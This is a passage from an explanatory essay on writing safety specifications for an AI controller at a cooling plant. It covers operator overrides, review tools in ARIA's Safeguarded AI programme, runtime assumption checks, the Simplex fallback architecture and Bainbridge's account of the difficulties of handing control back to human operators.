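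Engineers should treat an override as a reason to investigate, not as a correction to copy into the specification. They need a record of the plant's condition, what the controller and the operator each did, and the reason in the operator's own words. Having operators pick a reason from a menu is quicker but may produce little useful information, as in the hospitals where nurses gave "would not scan" as the reason for thousands of overrides. A lack of overrides is weak evidence that the rules are right, because operators may have missed a problem or learned that stopping the controller gets them into trouble.

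### Review tools in the Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding tools for much of this work. In the programme's thesis, Ammann describes authoring tools that would let people and AI systems write models and specifications together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formulas. Besides elicitation tools, the thesis calls for auditing tools that would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, to give people good reason to trust a specification before they rely on a proof.

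At the cooling plant, an elicitation tool might prompt the operator to describe the last time someone restarted the chiller, and an auditing tool might generate the start at 15:04. Ammann also wants the tools to support repeated revision, which matters because a plant's equipment and practices change.

ARIA has selected teams to build the interfaces, according to its programme page, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Neither the page nor the May 2026 thesis includes a test of whether such tools help people find missing rules. The closest evidence so far is from PICK's user studies, which tested how well people choose between candidates but didn't involve a plant or its operators. A convincing test would deliberately omit rules from the specification for a real or simulated plant and count how many of the omissions the plant's operators find with each tool.

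### What to do with a discovered practice

A review will reveal unwritten practices, and the engineer should not turn all of them into rules. Plant staff can add a practice to the specification, repair the equipment that makes it necessary, correct the written procedure or forbid the practice. Each choice needs different evidence and a different person to approve it.

| Choice | Example | Evidence needed | Who should decide |
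|---|---|---|---|
| Encode it | Resting the standby chiller for 120 minutes | How an early restart causes damage, and the manufacturer's limit | The engineer responsible for the chiller, after operators have reviewed scenarios |
| Repair the equipment | Subtracting 1.5 °C from the sensor's reading at low flow | A calibration test and the reason for the error | The maintenance manager, with the control engineer |
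| Correct the procedure | Running both pumps on the hottest afternoons | Why the ban existed, and a test showing that the new supply can cope | The procedure's owner, and the regulator if the ban is a licence condition |
| Forbid it | Scanning a spare barcode instead of the patient's wristband | A credible way in which the practice could cause serious harm | The manager responsible for safety, with power to stop it immediately |

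The best answer often combines two of these. The plant can encode the sensor correction today, replace the sensor next month and then delete the rule. If nobody deletes it, the controller will subtract 1.5 °C from an accurate reading and start the chiller too late. The plant should therefore record, with every temporary rule, the fault it compensates for and the person who will remove it.

A ban alone is also unlikely to stop a practice. The nurses' spare barcodes saved time on busy wards, and their official scanners often failed. If these problems weren't fixed, a ban would probably lead nurses to hide the shortcut, and engineers couldn't learn about it.

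The engineer will often have to decide what to specify before the evidence is complete. A sensible default depends on whether the practice adds a precaution or removes a protection. If operators wait before restarting a pump and nobody remembers why, the engineer can encode the wait for now, after checking that it does not conflict with another rule. The wait may reduce efficiency somewhat, but removing it could ruin the pump. If operators routinely ignore a limit and nobody remembers why the limit exists, the controller should keep to it until someone finds out.

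A long record without accidents is not enough to reverse this default, as the normalisation of deviance at NASA showed. If each use of a shortcut carries the same independent risk, the formula for random scenarios applies here too. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 uses without an accident rule out only risks above 1 in 100 per use. The risk could therefore still be 1 in 100, which would be far too high for anything that could kill someone.

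No group should make these decisions alone. Operators know what happens at the plant but may be used to a dangerous shortcut. The controller's developer may gain from relaxing a rule that reduces the controller's energy savings. Managers under commercial pressure can approve something unsafe, as JCO's did when they approved the steel buckets without telling the regulators. A reasonable arrangement is to let anyone propose a rule or temporarily tighten one, but to relax a safety rule only with approval from someone who understands the hazard and does not benefit from the change.

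People outside the plant may also need a say. Whether the chiller or the operating theatre should come first depends partly on what risk is acceptable, and the clinic bears most of that risk. Ammann asks more generally how the choices in a specification can be legitimate to the people they affect. ARIA has asked social scientists to study how such groups could deliberate and combine their preferences.

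### Can a specification ever be complete?

Some people will regard all this work as futile. They argue that operators deal with situations nobody foresaw, while a specification can only cover what its writers foresaw, so it cannot replace the operators' judgement. Hollnagel's account of unstable working conditions supports this argument, and so do the spacecraft that needed new software requirements after an unexpected cloud of debris. The ambulance dispatchers' list of relevant factors kept growing for as long as researchers watched them.

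The argument is right about complete instructions, but a safety specification only has to rule out what is unacceptable, so supporters of formal methods do not need to predict every event. They can keep the controller inside a small, well-understood region, check continually that the plant still matches the proof's assumptions, and hand control to something else if it does not.

The region must leave time for the handover. Suppose the clinic needs water below 12 °C. If the main chiller fails, the water warms by 0.2 °C a minute, and a simple backup system takes ten minutes to stop the rise. The controller must then hand over control by the time the water reaches 10 °C, because the water will warm by another 2 °C before the backup takes effect. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, likewise lets a complicated controller run the system as long as a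 simpler, verified controller could still recover from any mistake the complicated one makes.

Checks on the assumptions can be specific, such as comparing the chiller's sensor with the one in the main pipe and raising an alarm if they differ by more than half a degree. Ammann's thesis proposes a general check, in which software tests whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model. If a compressor used more power than the model predicted, the software could report this even if nobody knew why.

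This reply makes the lack of a complete specification much less serious. A cautious region can protect against dangers that nobody has identified. If operators have always kept the load on the thin wire below 300 amps, an engineer who limits the controller to loads in the records will protect the wire without knowing that it is thin. The limits have to cover timing as well as readings, since a controller could restart the chiller after five minutes while every temperature stayed in its usual range.

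Keeping the controller to familiar settings loses some of its advantage, because part of the energy savings in the cooling trials came from settings that the old controller had never used. An engineer who wants those savings has to go beyond the familiar settings, and should do so in small steps with operators reviewing each one.

The checks also fail to detect some dangers. The pressure reading at the site that lost its firefighting water looked normal, so comparing it with a model would not have revealed the problem. A voltage drop at the clinic would not appear in the cooling plant's data. Switching off also does not make every plant safe, because a nuclear reactor needs cooling after it shuts down and a clinic may need cooling during an operation.

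The incompleteness argument therefore shows that a proof does not make a plant safe, though a proof may still be worth having. The remaining risk depends heavily on what happens after the controller gives up control, and in most designs the last resort is a person.

### When people have to take over

Bainbridge, who had recorded steelworks operators thinking aloud, explained the weakness of relying on operators as a last resort in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch a system that seldom fails and take over when it does, which is when the work is hardest.

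People lose skills they do not use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner at running the plant. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of the time still relied on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have this experience. Watching is also difficult, because people cannot pay close attention to a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

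Operators who take over suddenly also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled processes manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. The water at the cooling plant warms by 0.2 °C a minute, so even if the remedy worked immediately, a person who needed 15 minutes to understand the situation would have to start when the water was at 9 °C. Someone who needed 30 minutes would have to start at 6 °C, which is colder than the water needs to be on an ordinary day. A direct handover to a person is therefore unrealistic here, and an automatic backup has to hold the plant steady while the crew works out what to do.

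Written procedures do not solve the problem either. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on those operators to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

Bainbridge argues from earlier research and experience, and does not measure how fast operators lose their skills or how many accidents result. Modern systems can also help more than those of 1983, for example by summarising the last hour's events for the person taking over. But the basic objection still holds, since such a summary can only include what the system recorded, and the handover may have happened because the system had misinterpreted something.

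Every method of checking a draft specification with operators needs operators who can tell a good action from a bad one, whether they are reading a written scenario, using a simulator or overriding the controller. The first crews to work with an AI controller will remember why it waits for the chiller to rest. Their successors may know only that it always waits, and would have no reason to object if a later version stopped waiting. Engineers who plan to ask operators about their unwritten rules should do so before the controller has been running for long.

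Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant manually for a short time in each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies as well as particular responses. As the controller improves, operators take over less often and need this training more. If five crews share one real handover a year, each crew will average one every five years.

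Manual running need not sacrifice much of the energy saving at a plant like this one. If an AI controller saves 10 per cent of the energy and crews run the plant manually for 5 per cent of the time, the saving falls to about 9.5 per cent. Those hours would also produce new records of how operators run the plant without the controller.
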